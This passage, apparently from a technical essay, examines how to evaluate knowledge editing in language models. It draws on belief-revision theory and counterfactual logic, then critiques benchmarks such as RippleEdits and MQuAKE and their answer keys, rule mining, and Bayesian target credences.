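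- She adds nothing that doesn't follow from her old beliefs together with the new sentence.
- If the new sentence conflicts with none of her old beliefs, she keeps them all.
- Logically equivalent sentences have the same effect.
- The two remaining rules relate accepting "A and B" to accepting A and then adding B.

These rules don't determine which old beliefs she should give up when there is a conflict. Suppose an agent believes $p$, "Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain", and "if $p$ then $q$", where $q$ is "Messi lives in France". She therefore also believes $q$. She then learns from a reliable source that $q$ is false. She must give up $q$, but that isn't enough, because $p$ and the conditional together imply it. She has three options:

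- She can keep $p$ and give up the conditional, so that Messi plays in Paris and lives abroad.
- She can keep the conditional and give up $p$. The conditional and not-$q$ then imply that he no longer plays for Paris Saint-Germain.
- She can give up both and have no opinion about his club.

All three are consistent, and the AGM rules allow each of them. So if an engineer edits a model to hold that Messi doesn't live in France, logic alone doesn't determine the correct answer to "Which club does Messi play for?"

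The agent needs to rank her beliefs by how reluctant she is to give them up. AGM theorists call this ranking *epistemic entrenchment*. Roughly, if she is surer that footballers live near their clubs than that Messi still plays in Paris, she gives up the belief about his club. She can also directly compare how plausible the two remaining situations are, that he has left the club or that he plays in Paris and lives abroad. If the news is that he lives in Florida, he has almost certainly left, but if he lives in Brussels, less than an hour and a half from Paris by train, he may not have.

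In *The Web of Belief* (1970), the philosophers W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian describe beliefs as a web, in which those near the core are harder to overturn than those at the edge, though any of them may eventually be overturned. People largely agree on the extremes. Almost anyone would give up a belief about a footballer's address before one about arithmetic. But the web doesn't help much in choosing between two beliefs about equally far from the edge, such as the club and the conditional. Hase and colleagues report that philosophers have made many attempts to say which beliefs an agent should give up but have not agreed on a theory.

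### Similar worlds and the hard cases

Suppositions and deliberate falsehoods also require a ranking, but of possible worlds. In the account the philosopher David Lewis developed in the 1970s, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the A-worlds (worlds where A is true) most similar to ours. His criteria favour worlds that match ours exactly until shortly before A and then diverge through a small departure from the usual course of events. So a model told to suppose that Messi plays for Inter Miami should still say he was in Paris in January 2023.

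The criteria work well for some counterfactuals and poorly for others. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning from a reliable source that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both might be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country. The usual test would measure the probability the edited model assigns to "American" as Obama's nationality, but nobody knows what it should be. Looking for the smallest change to the world doesn't settle it, because an American Trudeau could not have sat in the Canadian parliament without also being a Canadian citizen, and a Canadian Obama could not have been president of the United States.

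Although neither nationality has a known right answer, the two answers constrain each other. If each man has only one nationality, Trudeau is American in every world where Obama is. So a model that gives a 60% probability to Obama being American must give the same probability to Trudeau, which leaves at most 40% for Trudeau being Canadian. A model that gives 60% to "American" for Obama and 60% to "Canadian" for Trudeau has not fully incorporated the edit.

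Such cases are common, because denying a fact seldom specifies what is true instead. Hase and colleagues ask where the British prime minister would live if not at 10 Downing Street. Several answers are possible, and there is little reason to prefer one.

With the claim that the moon is made of cheese, it is hard to imagine even one plausible world. Hase and colleagues ask whether the Apollo missions would then have brought back cheese and reported it as rock. They would like to test such edits, because a developer should be able to change any belief in a model, including those at the core of its web. But core beliefs have the most consequences, and nobody can list them. The edits that would test a method hardest are therefore the ones with the least usable answer keys. (They allow that for a claim like 2 + 2 = 5, one might reasonably expect no revision process to cope.)

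An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" poses a different problem, because it comes without a source or any surrounding conversation. A reader would want to know whether someone had moved the tower, built a copy or made a joke, since the answer affects which other beliefs should change. The Space Needle was built for Seattle's 1962 World's Fair. If someone has since moved the tower, the fair still took place in Seattle. If the tower has always been in London, either the fair was held there too or the tower was built on a different continent from the fair.

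Because the request names no source, it is also unclear whether the model should believe the sentence at all. A developer who edits the weights wants the model to accept the change, but may also want it to doubt a stranger who types the same sentence into a chat window. Hase asks in his talk why a language model should trust a falsehood that comes with no source, such as the claim that Big Ben is not in London, and notes that models learn surprising claims more slowly. With in-context editing, the reply "The Space Needle is in Seattle" could therefore be a failed edit or a sensible refusal to believe a stranger. Hase and colleagues say that current evaluations do not distinguish the two.

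Even when the request is clear and comes from a trusted source, the right conclusions may depend on what the model already believed. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so seeing a green apple should make a person slightly more confident that all ravens are black. How much more depends on how many objects they think they have yet to see, so two people can rationally change their minds by different amounts after seeing the same apple. Suppose every raven so far has been black, and each unseen object independently has a 1% chance of being a raven of another colour. With $N$ unseen objects, the probability that all ravens are black is $0.99^N$. If only one object is left and it is a green apple, the probability rises from 99% to 100%. With a hundred objects left, the same apple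 raises it from 36.6% to 37.0%.

The same applies to Messi's residence. If one model holds that footballers nearly always live close to their clubs and another holds that many commute by plane, the two should give different answers after the same edit. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked a model's background beliefs before judging its conclusions. They suggest identifying these beliefs by prompting the model or probing its internal activations, so that an evaluator can tell a faulty revision from a reasonable conclusion based on unusual premises. This means asking more questions before the edit. It also means that a wrong answer can count as a correct revision if it follows from a wrong background belief. Such an answer is acceptable when testing whether the model revises well, but not when the model needs to be right about the world.

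Hase and colleagues also question whether a language model has beliefs to revise. It may be more like a simulator of the many people who wrote its training text, and then an edit doesn't specify whose beliefs should change. Or it may be more like a database, which has no aim to be consistent, so its developers are responsible for keeping it consistent. They reply that training models to give truthful answers pushes them towards a single view of the world, though nobody knows how far. An evaluator doesn't have to resolve this, because someone who relies on a model's answers needs Messi's club and league to match whether the model is an agent or a database. The question matters more for interpreting a failure, which may come from the editing method, from a model that was never consistent, or from a prompt that made the model imitate a different speaker.

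### Prince's new brother

A request can be ambiguous even when everyone agrees that it describes a real fact from a reliable source. RippleEdits contains an example. Cohen and colleagues illustrate their tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. In their illustration, this edit should not change Prince's mother. But when they explain how they generate test questions, they give the rule

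$$(e, \text{sibling}, e') \;\wedge\; (e', \text{mother}, z') \;\Rightarrow\; (e, \text{mother}, z'),$$

which means that a person's mother is also the mother of their siblings. By this rule, Prince's mother should become whoever Nicholas's mother is.

The conflict arises because "sibling" covers several family relationships. The last column of the table concerns Tyka Nelson, who has the same two parents as Prince.

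| Nicholas is Prince's | Do they share a mother? | Tyka Nelson is Nicholas's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full brother | Yes | Full sister |
| Half-brother through their mother | Yes | Half-sister |
| Half-brother through their father | No | Half-sister |
| Adopted brother | Legally but not biologically | Adoptive sister |
| Stepbrother | No | Stepsister |

The rule fails for stepbrothers and for half-brothers who share only a father. Even if the two men share a mother, she could be the woman the database lists for Nicholas, as the rule implies, or the woman it lists for Prince. Siblinghood is symmetric, so the rule also gives Nicholas the mother listed for Prince. Applying it both ways to the original records would swap the two mothers, and the brothers would still have different ones.

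Keeping Prince's mother the same is the more sensible choice, because many sources name her and a previously unknown brother is much less surprising than a different mother. In AGM terms, the belief about Prince's mother is well entrenched. But this is a judgement about plausibility, and changing the mother might be more sensible for an obscure person with a famous new sibling.

For each relation, Cohen and colleagues list the relations that depend on it. They use rules to derive new answers for the listed relations, and they test that the subject's other relations stay the same. The question about Prince's mother therefore can't test both change and preservation, because "mother" is either on the list for "sibling" or not. They released the rules with their code, so anyone reusing the benchmark should look up the entry for "sibling" and, if "mother" is there, drop the questions about mothers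 or limit them to full siblings.

Their quality check would not have caught the conflict because it tested only whether the types matched, so that a question about someone's sibling had a person as its answer and not a city. They examined 200 random questions and all of them passed, but a question with the wrong woman as Prince's mother would also have passed.

The reverse rule is much safer. If two people have the same mother, they are at least half-siblings, so an edit that gives someone a new mother also gives them new siblings. The edit about Nicholas doesn't settle who the mother is, but Tyka Nelson is some kind of sister to him in every row of the table. An evaluator can test that without knowing which family tree the requester had in mind.

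### How much is subjective

Many consequences of an edit are not in dispute, because rejecting them would mean misunderstanding a name or a relation. This is true even though Hase calls ripple effects "highly subjective" and the cases of Obama, the moon and Prince's mother support him. An edit to a fact about Prince should also hold for Prince Roger Nelson, because both names refer to the same man. If Nicholas is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Nicholas's sibling, and if Messi plays for Inter Miami, then Inter Miami's players include Messi.

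A single edit can have some consequences that hold on any reading of the request and others that depend on the reading. Cohen and colleagues consider moving Rome from Italy to France, and say that this changes both the country of the Colosseum and the language spoken in Rome. The Colosseum is in Rome, so it is now in France on any reading. But Romans would still speak Italian if the border moved yesterday, and would probably speak French if the request describes a world in which Rome has been French for centuries. If the request corrects an error, the language is hard to determine, because so much else about Rome would also have to be wrong.

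This suggests that "subjective" is too broad a word for these disagreements. People who disagree about the language of Rome may have different requests in mind, and asking the requester would settle that. People who disagree about whether siblings share a mother may be using "sibling" differently, and a definition would settle that. Those who disagree about where Messi lives could look up how often footballers live near their clubs. In the case of Obama and Trudeau, people could agree on the request, the definitions and the evidence and still rank the possible worlds differently, so only this kind of disagreement is subjective in a way that more careful work can't remove.

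Evaluators can therefore test aliases and inverse relations immediately, and many of the disputed consequences once the requester has given more detail. Consequences that remain disputed even then should be rare for real changes such as transfers and elections, which have dates and sources, and common for randomly generated falsehoods.

### The evaluator's choices

Stating how the request should be read is the easiest remedy, and it should come first because it removes the most ambiguity. The evaluator records whether the world has changed, the model was wrong, or the new fact is a supposition or a deliberate falsehood, and adds a date and a source if available. Making the relation more precise also helps. "Nicholas is Prince's half-brother through their father" adds one line to the dataset and settles whether they share a mother. The prompt must contain the same information as the answer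 key. If only the evaluator knows that Rome changed hands yesterday, the answer "French" can't be counted as the model's error.

Some questions will still have several reasonable answers, and the evaluator can accept any of them. Hase and colleagues found that CounterFact gives "actor" as Tom Hanks's profession, although a web search lists thirteen professions for him. A fair answer key would accept any profession he really has. Sometimes listing the wrong answers is easier. If the prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the evaluator can reject that address and accept almost any other residence in or near London. The evaluator should decide which answers are acceptable before seeing the model's answers, since almost any answer can seem reasonable afterwards.

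When answers depend on one another, the evaluator can score whether they are consistent. After the edit about Obama and Trudeau, a model passes if it gives both men the same nationality. For Prince and Nicholas, the evaluator can ask whether they are full brothers and then check that the answers about their mothers are consistent with that answer. A model that gives Peruvian as both politicians' nationality would also pass, so a consistency score works best together with a set of acceptable answers, which here might include only American and Canadian.

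For other questions, the best answer is an uncertain one. If the model learns only that the prime minister has moved out of Downing Street, "I don't know" is a better answer than a confident guess about where the prime minister lives now. A model that always says "I don't know" would do well on a test made up only of such questions, so the evaluator should also include related questions that still have definite answers, such as who the prime minister is, and accept uncertainty only where the request creates it.

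Finally, the evaluator can drop a question. This is the right choice for questions about the Apollo missions after an edit saying the moon is made of cheese, and for claims too vague to be true or false. Hase and colleagues found "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck" labelled as true in a dataset used for editing, although people disagree about whether someone with \$20 left at the end of the month counts. Dropping questions skews the results when the difficult ones all concern the same kind of edit. An evaluator who drops every question about the consequences of overturning a core belief can still report a high score, but it will apply only to edits of peripheral beliefs. The published dataset should therefore include the dropped questions, with the reason for dropping each one.

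## Testing consequences that follow by rule

Many consequences of an edit follow from the meaning of a relation or from combining two facts, so a program can work them out and write the test questions. The program needs a *knowledge graph*, a network of fact triples in which people, places and organisations are points and relations are the arrows between them. For the Messi edit, the program redirects Messi's "plays for" arrow from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. It then finds the "league" arrow from Inter Miami to Major League Soccer and combines the two facts into a question about which league Messi's club plays in.

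Other consequences have to be worked out by rule. For the RippleEdits benchmark, Cohen and colleagues took a graph of facts from Wikidata and wrote the rules by hand. They list sibling, brother, sister, aunt and uncle among the relations that depend on "mother". If an edit gives someone a new mother, her other children become the expected answer when the model is tested on that person's siblings. Each relation has a template, such as "The date of birth of [person] is", which turns a fact into a sentence for the model to complete.

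The program keeps the old answer for any relation that isn't on the list, so an overlooked dependency can put a wrong answer in the benchmark. For example, if "country of residence" is missing from the list for "plays for", the answer key will list France as Messi's country of residence even after the edit moves him to a team in Miami.

### Six kinds of question

One edit that Cohen and colleagues use as an illustration replaces Bill Gates's wife, Melinda Gates, with Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, a sixteenth-century Italian noblewoman. If we write an edit as $(e, r, o) \to (e, r, o^*)$, then $e$ is Bill Gates, $r$ is "spouse" and $o^*$ is Malaspina. RippleEdits has six criteria:

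- *Logical generalisation* applies the hand-written rules. Marriage is symmetric, so Malaspina's husband should now be Bill Gates.
- *Compositionality I* combines the edit with a fact about the new object. If the graph contains $(o^*, r', z^*)$, then following $r$ and then $r'$ from $e$ should lead to $z^*$. A question of this kind might ask where Bill Gates's wife was born.
- *Compositionality II* combines the edit with a fact that has the edited subject as its object. If the graph contains $(e', r', e)$, then following $r'$ and then $r$ from $e'$ should lead to $o^*$. Since Bill Gates is Jennifer Gates's father, the wife of Jennifer Gates's father should be Malaspina.
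- *Subject aliasing* asks for the edited fact under the subject's other names, such as William Henry Gates III.
- *Preservation* applies to relations that can have several objects. When Prince gains a brother, Tyka Nelson should still be his sister.
- *Relation specificity* checks the subject's relations that are not on the list of dependents, such as Bill Gates's date of birth.

### A test sheet for Messi's transfer

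The sheet below is for the request "Lionel Messi has played for Inter Miami since July 2023", with questions asked in August 2023. An answer is *strict* if it follows from the request, the meanings of the words, and facts that the transfer doesn't change. It is *likely* if it also depends on what usually happens.

| Criterion | Question | Passing answer | Does the edit change it? | Strict or likely |
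| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical generalisation | Is Messi in Inter Miami's squad? | Yes | Yes | Strict |
| Logical generalisation | Is Messi in Paris Saint-Germain's squad? | No | Yes | Strict |
| Logical generalisation | Which country does Messi live in? | United States | Yes | Likely |
| Compositionality I | Which league does Messi's club play in? | Major League Soccer | Yes | Strict |
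| Compositionality I | Name an owner of Messi's club. | David Beckham, Jorge Mas or Jose Mas | Yes | Strict |
| Compositionality I | Who coaches Messi's club? | Gerardo Martino | Yes | Strict |
| Compositionality II | Which club does Antonela Roccuzzo's husband play for? | Inter Miami | Yes | Strict |
| Compositionality II | Which club does the captain of the 2022 World Cup winners play for? | Inter Miami | Yes | Strict |
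| Subject aliasing | Which club does Leo Messi play for? | Inter Miami | Yes | Strict |
| Preservation | Which national team does Messi play for? | Argentina | No | Likely |
| Preservation | Which club did Messi join from Barcelona in 2021? | Paris Saint-Germain | No | Strict |
| Relation specificity | In which city was Messi born? | Rosario | No | Strict |
| Relation specificity | Who is Messi's mother? | Celia Cuccittini | No | Strict |
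| Relation specificity | Is Messi an Argentine citizen? | Yes | No | Likely |

Each composition question depends on a second fact. "Major League Soccer" is the right answer only because Inter Miami plays there, so the evaluator should check before the edit that the model knows the club's league. The coach question is harder because the model's second fact may be outdated. If its training data end in early 2023, it will probably name Phil Neville, whom the club dismissed that June. That answer is wrong, but it follows from the edit and the outdated belief. The evaluator can make Martino's appointment a second edit, state it in the prompt, or accept Neville as correct.

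The preservation questions are there because Wikidata records national teams and former clubs under the same relation as the current club. An editing method that replaced every team on the list with Inter Miami would get the current club right but wrongly remove Argentina.

RippleEdits doesn't label its answers as strict or likely, and Cohen and colleagues say only that the transfer "might" affect both Messi's league and his country of residence. An evaluator who keeps test items with likely answers should report their results separately, because an answer that he lives outside the United States could conceivably be right.

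### RippleEdits and its 2023 results

Cohen and colleagues wrote rules and templates for 54 relations and applied them to three sets of edits.

| Subset | Source of the edits | Edits | Questions per edit | Wikidata facts per subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recent | Real facts that entered Wikidata or changed there in a 250-day period after July 2022 | 2,000 | 26.8 | 31.7 |
| Random | False facts about subjects from ten bands of popularity | 1,000 | 18.8 | 13.3 |
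| Popular | False facts about subjects with much-viewed Wikipedia pages | 1,000 | 25.6 | 115.2 |

The paper gives the benchmark's size as 5K edits, but these subsets total 4,000, with about 98,000 questions. To make a false fact, the program takes an object from another triple with the same relation, so a country's new capital is always a city. Every question concerns a fact within two hops (two arrows in the graph) of the edit's subject or object. Later researchers have reused the edits with other questions. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), for example, regroups the related facts into those that should change with the edit and those that should stay the same.

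In 2023, Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models with between 1.5 and 20 billion parameters. They counted only successful edits and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. Weight editing scored between 38 and 66 on average, depending on the model, method and subset. In-context editing did better. On the random subset, it scored 82.5 with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, compared with 48.7 for ROME.

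These averages give the six criteria equal weight, although edits in the recent subset have an average of 11.7 questions on compositionality I and 0.6 on preservation. High scores on easy criteria can therefore hide a poor score on a difficult one. GPT-3 with in-context editing averaged 82.8 on the recent subset, partly because it scored perfectly on aliases and preservation, but it scored only 33.3 on logical generalisation.

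Logical generalisation was also much worse for popular subjects than for random ones. With ROME on GPT-J, the score was 53.8 for random subjects and 5.5 for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because an edit to a popular subject affects more facts, a number they call the edit's *severity*.

An error analysis then covered 200 failures for each of six combinations of model and method. The model gave its old answer in 10% to 32% of these failures. In the rest, it gave a different wrong answer, produced unrelated text, or abstained with something like "unknown" or "a mystery". So a failure didn't usually mean that the edit had no effect on related facts. Abstentions made up 71% of the failures with in-context editing on LLaMA. An abstention is a failure when the consequence is strict, but it may be a reasonable answer when the consequence is only likely. The error analysis doesn't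 separate these two cases.

Cohen and colleagues checked 200 questions for grammar and entity types, and 98.5% of the questions were grammatical. But they didn't check whether the expected answer follows from the edit, so a question would have passed whether it expected Messi to live in the United States or to stay in France.

### MQuAKE and its chains of facts

*MQuAKE* (2023) focuses on composition and uses longer chains. Each question links two to four facts from Wikidata, one or more of which have been edited. One question is in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters.

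| Step | Before the edits | After the edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creator of WALL-E | Andrew Stanton | James Watt (edited) |
| Creator's employer | Pixar | University of Glasgow |
| Employer's headquarters | Emeryville | Beijing (edited) |

No edit changes the middle step, so the program looks up James Watt, the Scottish engineer, and finds that he worked for the University of Glasgow. "Beijing" then follows strictly, provided that every unedited fact stays as it is. But if Watt had made an animated film in 2008, he could hardly have worked in Glasgow in the eighteenth century. The answer key therefore makes sense only if everyone treats the edits as suppositions that change the listed triples and nothing else. That assumption is much safer for a real transfer such as Messi's, because the transfer gives no reason to doubt which league Inter Miami plays in.

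MQuAKE covers 37 relations. Its main part has more than 9,000 cases with false edits, and a smaller part uses real changes over time. GPT-3.5 wrote three phrasings of each question, and a model passes if it answers any of them correctly. In the first version of *MQuAKE*, GPT-J gave the old answer to 43.4% of the questions in the main part before editing, and the new answer to only 7.6% after ROME made the edits. A corrected version from 2024 reports 40.5% and 7.4%. Editing methods that did well on paraphrases of the edited fact often failed these questions.

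A correct final answer doesn't prove that the model used the edit. A model that wrongly places Messi at LA Galaxy will still put him in Major League Soccer. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore proposes a stricter score, which requires every intermediate answer to match the correct chain. This works only if the model answers in explicit steps. Another option is to ask about each step separately, as *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) does for 599 two-step questions from MQuAKE. The edited fact is the first step in 240 of them and the second in 359. The separate answers show whether a model has lost the edit, lost the other fact, or kept both but failed to combine them.

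The questions can also be wrong. *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) audited a 3,000-case subset that most later researchers have used. In 672 cases, all three phrasings of the question leave out part of the chain. One chain runs from the theologian Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but the questions ask about Mohler's own religion. An edit to his employer should change the answer at the end of the chain but not the answer to the question as written.

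Other errors appear when an evaluator applies many edits together. For example, one case makes the Indian actor Kamal Haasan an American citizen, while another relies on his real citizenship. Three cases change the maker of the Ford Mustang, one to Nintendo and two to Fiat. When the evaluator applies the edits from all 3,000 cases at once, 998 cases have an answer that conflicts with another case's edit. If the evaluator applies the edits from 100 cases and asks the questions from the other 2,900 to check that those answers haven't changed, 2,013 cases have a wrong answer key.

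These conflicts don't explain GPT-J's low score, because ROME's edits were made and tested one case at a time, though missing steps could have lowered the score somewhat. The conflicts matter more for methods that handle many edits. With 1,000 cases edited, the faulty answer key hid much of the difference between two such methods. Zhong and colleagues' own method, which keeps the edits in a small knowledge graph outside the model, scored 36.1% on the original questions and 57.4% on the corrected ones, while an older method, MeLLo, scored 14.4% and 14.6%.

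### Mining rules from a graph

Writing rules by hand limits a benchmark to a few dozen relations. A program can instead look for patterns in the graph and count how often they hold. Suppose the pattern $B$ is "X is married to Y, and X is a citizen of Z", and the conclusion $H$ is "Y is a citizen of Z". The rule's confidence is

$$\text{conf}(B \Rightarrow H) = \frac{\text{number of cases where } B \text{ and } H \text{ hold}}{\text{number of cases where } B \text{ holds}}.$$

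This formula treats a missing fact as an exception, so a couple counts against the rule if the graph lists no citizenship for Y. AMIE, a program for mining rules, has an alternative measure that counts the couple as an exception only if the graph lists some other citizenship for Y.

In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) mined rules for the relations in RippleEdits. For each relation, they sampled 10,000 Wikidata facts and looked for other two- or three-step paths that often connect the same two entities. For instance, a person's nationality is often the country of the city where they were born. The search, which also covered inverse relations, produced 3,120 candidate rules. A language model graded these on a scale that included "True", "Usually True" and "Sometimes True". Dong and colleagues kept the roughly 180 rules that received either of the top two grades. They use these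 rules to find further facts to edit, but the same rules could generate test questions.

Keeping both grades puts strict and likely consequences in the same list. The grades aren't fully reliable either. For example, the model graded as "True" the rule that if Y is X's father, then X's siblings are Y's children, which fails for half-siblings who share only a mother. *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing* (2024) also uses a threshold to filter its rules, because low-quality rules predict unreliable facts. A threshold removes rules that fail often, but the rules that pass can still have exceptions.

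In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) use mined rules to write the tests. They start with questions from two existing datasets, MQuAKE and MLaKE, and identify the people and things each question mentions. They retrieve facts about those people and things from DBpedia, a knowledge graph based on Wikipedia, and use AMIE3 to mine rules from those facts. They then give the relevant rules and facts to a language model, which writes new questions with answers.

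The benchmark's main example is a rule about married couples. An edit changes the citizenship of the actress Valerie Hobson from the United Kingdom to Australia, and under the rule, her husband's nationality should change too. But nobody who learned that Hobson was Australian would conclude that her second husband, the British war minister John Profumo, was also Australian. Spouses often share a citizenship because they grew up in the same country, and changing one spouse's citizenship doesn't change where the other grew up. The rule is therefore good for guessing an unknown nationality but much worse for predicting the effect of an edit.

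Some of the published sample questions have little to do with their rules. One rule says that if two entries share a thumbnail image, one is the main topic of the other. The question that accompanies it asks for Carl Sagan's occupation. Another question asks where Sagan studied and gives the answer as Cornell University, where he taught. (He took his degrees at the University of Chicago.)

The answers have a more basic problem. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues define the correct answer as the one that follows from the edit, but in their procedure the model that writes the questions is given only the rules and the facts from DBpedia, not the edit. Many of its questions may therefore be about facts that the edit doesn't change.

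The results for GPT-2 models are hard to interpret. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the expected one. The gap they report between edited facts and their consequences, up to 24 points, comes from finetuning GPT-2 Large, which scored 24.58 on the edited facts from MLaKE and 0.45 on the generated questions about their consequences. With Knowledge Neurons, which changes the neurons associated with a fact, GPT-2 XL scored higher on the generated questions (14.26) than on the edited facts (1.34).

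After a Knowledge Neurons edit, the model hardly ever gives the new fact. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues take the method's result as a sign that it generalises well, but a simpler explanation is that most of the edits failed and the model went on answering questions about unchanged facts. Checking this would require the unedited model's score on the same questions, and the results tables cover only edited models. The experiment shows that rule mining can produce test questions with little effort, but it is weak evidence about how well edits spread.

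### Missing facts

Hand-written rules also depend on the graph being complete, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Wikidata may be incomplete or out of date. If an edit makes a woman someone else's mother, and Wikidata lists only two of her four children, the sibling question will accept only those two names. A model that correctly names one of the other two will fail. If Wikidata lists none of her children, the program can't write the question. The benchmark therefore tests fewer consequences for obscure people than for famous ones, even when the rules are the same.

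The model may also lack a fact that the graph contains, as with Inter Miami's new coach. Dong and colleagues made three versions of the RippleEdits questions to deal with this. One keeps only questions for which the model has the connecting fact. Another changes the expected answer to fit the model's version of that fact, so "Phil Neville" would count as correct. The third states the fact in the prompt. The table gives scores for Llama-3-8B after editing with a variant of MEMIT.

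| Questions | Logical generalisation | Composition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 19.3% | 33.2% |
| Model already has the connecting fact | 19.5% | 34.6% |
| Answer key follows the model's beliefs | 19.6% | 30.7% |
| Prompt states the connecting fact | 33.1% | 68.4% |

The first three rows are nearly the same, so missing or different background facts explain few of the failures. The model often had both facts it needed but didn't combine them. The large rise in the last row is harder to interpret because a prompt that says Inter Miami plays in Major League Soccer already contains the answer to the question about Messi's league, so the model could pass by copying it.

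### Beyond two hops

The number of possible questions grows quickly with the length of the chain. In the recent subset of RippleEdits, the new object of an edit appears in 192 Wikidata facts on average. If each of these facts led to another entity with as many facts, one more hop would give about 37,000 facts. Most would be of no interest, and an edit should leave many of them unchanged.

Cohen and colleagues don't test whether distant facts stay the same after an edit. For example, RippleEdits has no question to check that changing the capital of France leaves the population of Poland unchanged. They say such a test would be hard to build because it is unclear how a program should decide which distant facts an edit affects. Rinberg and colleagues can measure accuracy on much more distant topics in RippleBench because they use no rules. They deliberately don't define a good result, so the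 benchmark measures how far the effects of a change spread, but not whether those effects are right.

A consequence can be many steps from the edited fact and still be certain. Zhong and colleagues ask which car the wife of the owner of Messi's club used to get to school in the 1980s. Before Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the question had no answer, because a Qatari investment fund owned most of the Paris club. Now the answer is a Rolls-Royce, since David Beckham co-owns Inter Miami and his wife Victoria went to school in one. The chain goes from Messi to his club, its owner, the owner's wife and her car, and each step is on record. Messi's country of residence is only one step from him in the graph, but it is only likely, because no rule makes it certain.

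## Testing consequences that are only probable

Suppose an engineer edits a model's belief about where someone studied, from a law school to a school of architecture. The edit should raise the model's *credence* (its degree of belief, expressed as a probability) that this person is an architect, but not to certainty, because plenty of architecture graduates do something else. The evaluator therefore has to know how much the credence should rise. Asking for the person's occupation and marking the answer right or wrong won't measure this, because a model whose credence in "architect" rises from 5% to 60% gives the same answer as one whose credence rises to 99%.

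### Asking people for the number

Hase and colleagues use the example of a newly discovered species to explain why it is hard to get a target credence by asking people for one. An editor tells a model that the species is a vertebrate, and the evaluator wants to know what probability the model should now give to its being venomous.

Most people don't know how common venom is among vertebrates, so the evaluator needs experts. But experts can reasonably disagree, because the evidence about known species is incomplete and nobody knows what the undiscovered ones are like. One zoologist might base an estimate on all known vertebrates, and another only on the groups in which new species still turn up often. People are also poor at putting numbers on their uncertainty, so the statements someone rates as 20% likely may not come true one time in five.

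Even when every expert answers, the evaluator must combine the answers into one label. Suppose six experts put the probability that the species is venomous at 5% and four put it at 60%. The mean is 27%, which none of them believes. A majority vote on whether the species is probably venomous gives "no" and hides the four who disagree. Hase and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that judgements about whether one sentence follows from another sometimes cluster around two values like this, and that models trained on majority votes don't learn how the judgements were spread. There is no agreed method for combining the experts' answers. The evaluator could accept any credence between the lowest and highest answers, but most models would fall between 5% and 60% whatever the edit had done to them.

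### A world with known probabilities

Hase and colleagues avoid the need for human labels by inventing a world and training a language model from scratch on a description of it. Because they know all the evidence in the training data, they can calculate what an ideal reasoner would conclude from it.

The entities, such as people and places, and the ten relations between them come from Wikidata. Hase and colleagues arrange the relations in five pairs, each with an *upstream* relation that makes some values of a *downstream* relation more likely. For example, where someone studied affects their occupation, place of birth affects citizenship, and an athlete's position affects their team. They chose pairs that often occur together in Wikidata, regardless of whether one relation causes the other, so in this world a subject's sport also affects its time zone.

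A program then writes short sentences such as "Arthur Green occupation architect". For each subject and relation, it draws ten objects, which can differ, but at least six are the most probable one. About a fifth of the facts have a known upstream fact. For these, the program draws objects according to their frequencies in Wikidata, so someone from a given school gets an occupation in proportion to how common it is among that school's graduates. For the others, it draws from the true object and a randomly chosen wrong one. The program also adds sentences that call a statement true or false, and sentences that combine statements with "and", "or" and "not". The corpus covers 100,000 facts in 204 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

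Hase and colleagues trained a transformer with 83 million parameters on five passes through this corpus, and it memorised more than 90% of the facts. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the corpus, to play the part of the ideal reasoner. It is a *Categorical-Dirichlet* model: a categorical distribution gives each possible object a probability, and a Dirichlet distribution represents uncertainty about what those probabilities are. In practice the calculation comes down to counting. If $n_o$ sentences give object $o$ for subject $s$ and relation $r$, and there are $K$ possible objects, then

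$$P(o \mid s, r) = \frac{1 + n_o}{K + \sum_{o'} n_{o'}}.$$

The 1 and the $K$ come from a uniform prior, which has the same effect as having already seen every object once.

For a downstream relation, the Bayesian model has to allow for its uncertainty about the upstream one. To find the probability of an occupation, it takes each school the person might have attended, multiplies the share of that school's graduates who have the occupation by the probability that the person went there, and adds up the results:

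$$P(o_d \mid s, r_d) = \sum_{o_u} P(o_d \mid r_d, r_u, o_u)\, P(o_u \mid s, r_u).$$

Here $u$ marks the upstream relation and its object, and $d$ marks the downstream ones. The shares are calculated across everyone in the corpus. Because a person's school is uncertain, the model divides each sentence about their occupation among the candidate schools. If Harvard is the school in 80% of the sentences about Arthur Green's education and Yale is the school in the other 20%, each sentence about his occupation counts as 0.8 of an observation for Harvard and 0.2 for Yale.

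In the Bayesian model, an edit request is a number of extra sightings of the new fact, so it has a stated weight of evidence, which ordinary edit requests lack. Hase and colleagues define two weights, 1,000 sightings and the smallest number that raises the credence in the new fact to at least 95%. All their reported results use the second.

### Two schools and one architect

Suppose there are only two schools, A and B. The corpus has ten sentences about where Arthur Green studied, nine for A and one for B. One graduate in ten from A is an architect, and seven in ten from B. The uniform prior adds one sighting to each school, so the credence that he went to A is 10/12 and the credence that he went to B is 2/12. The probability that he is an architect is then

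$$0.1 \times \tfrac{10}{12} + 0.7 \times \tfrac{2}{12} = 0.20.$$

An edit now says that he studied at B, with a weight of 1,000 sightings. The count for B goes from 2 to 1,002 and the total from 12 to 1,012, which gives

$$0.1 \times \tfrac{10}{1012} + 0.7 \times \tfrac{1002}{1012} \approx 0.69.$$

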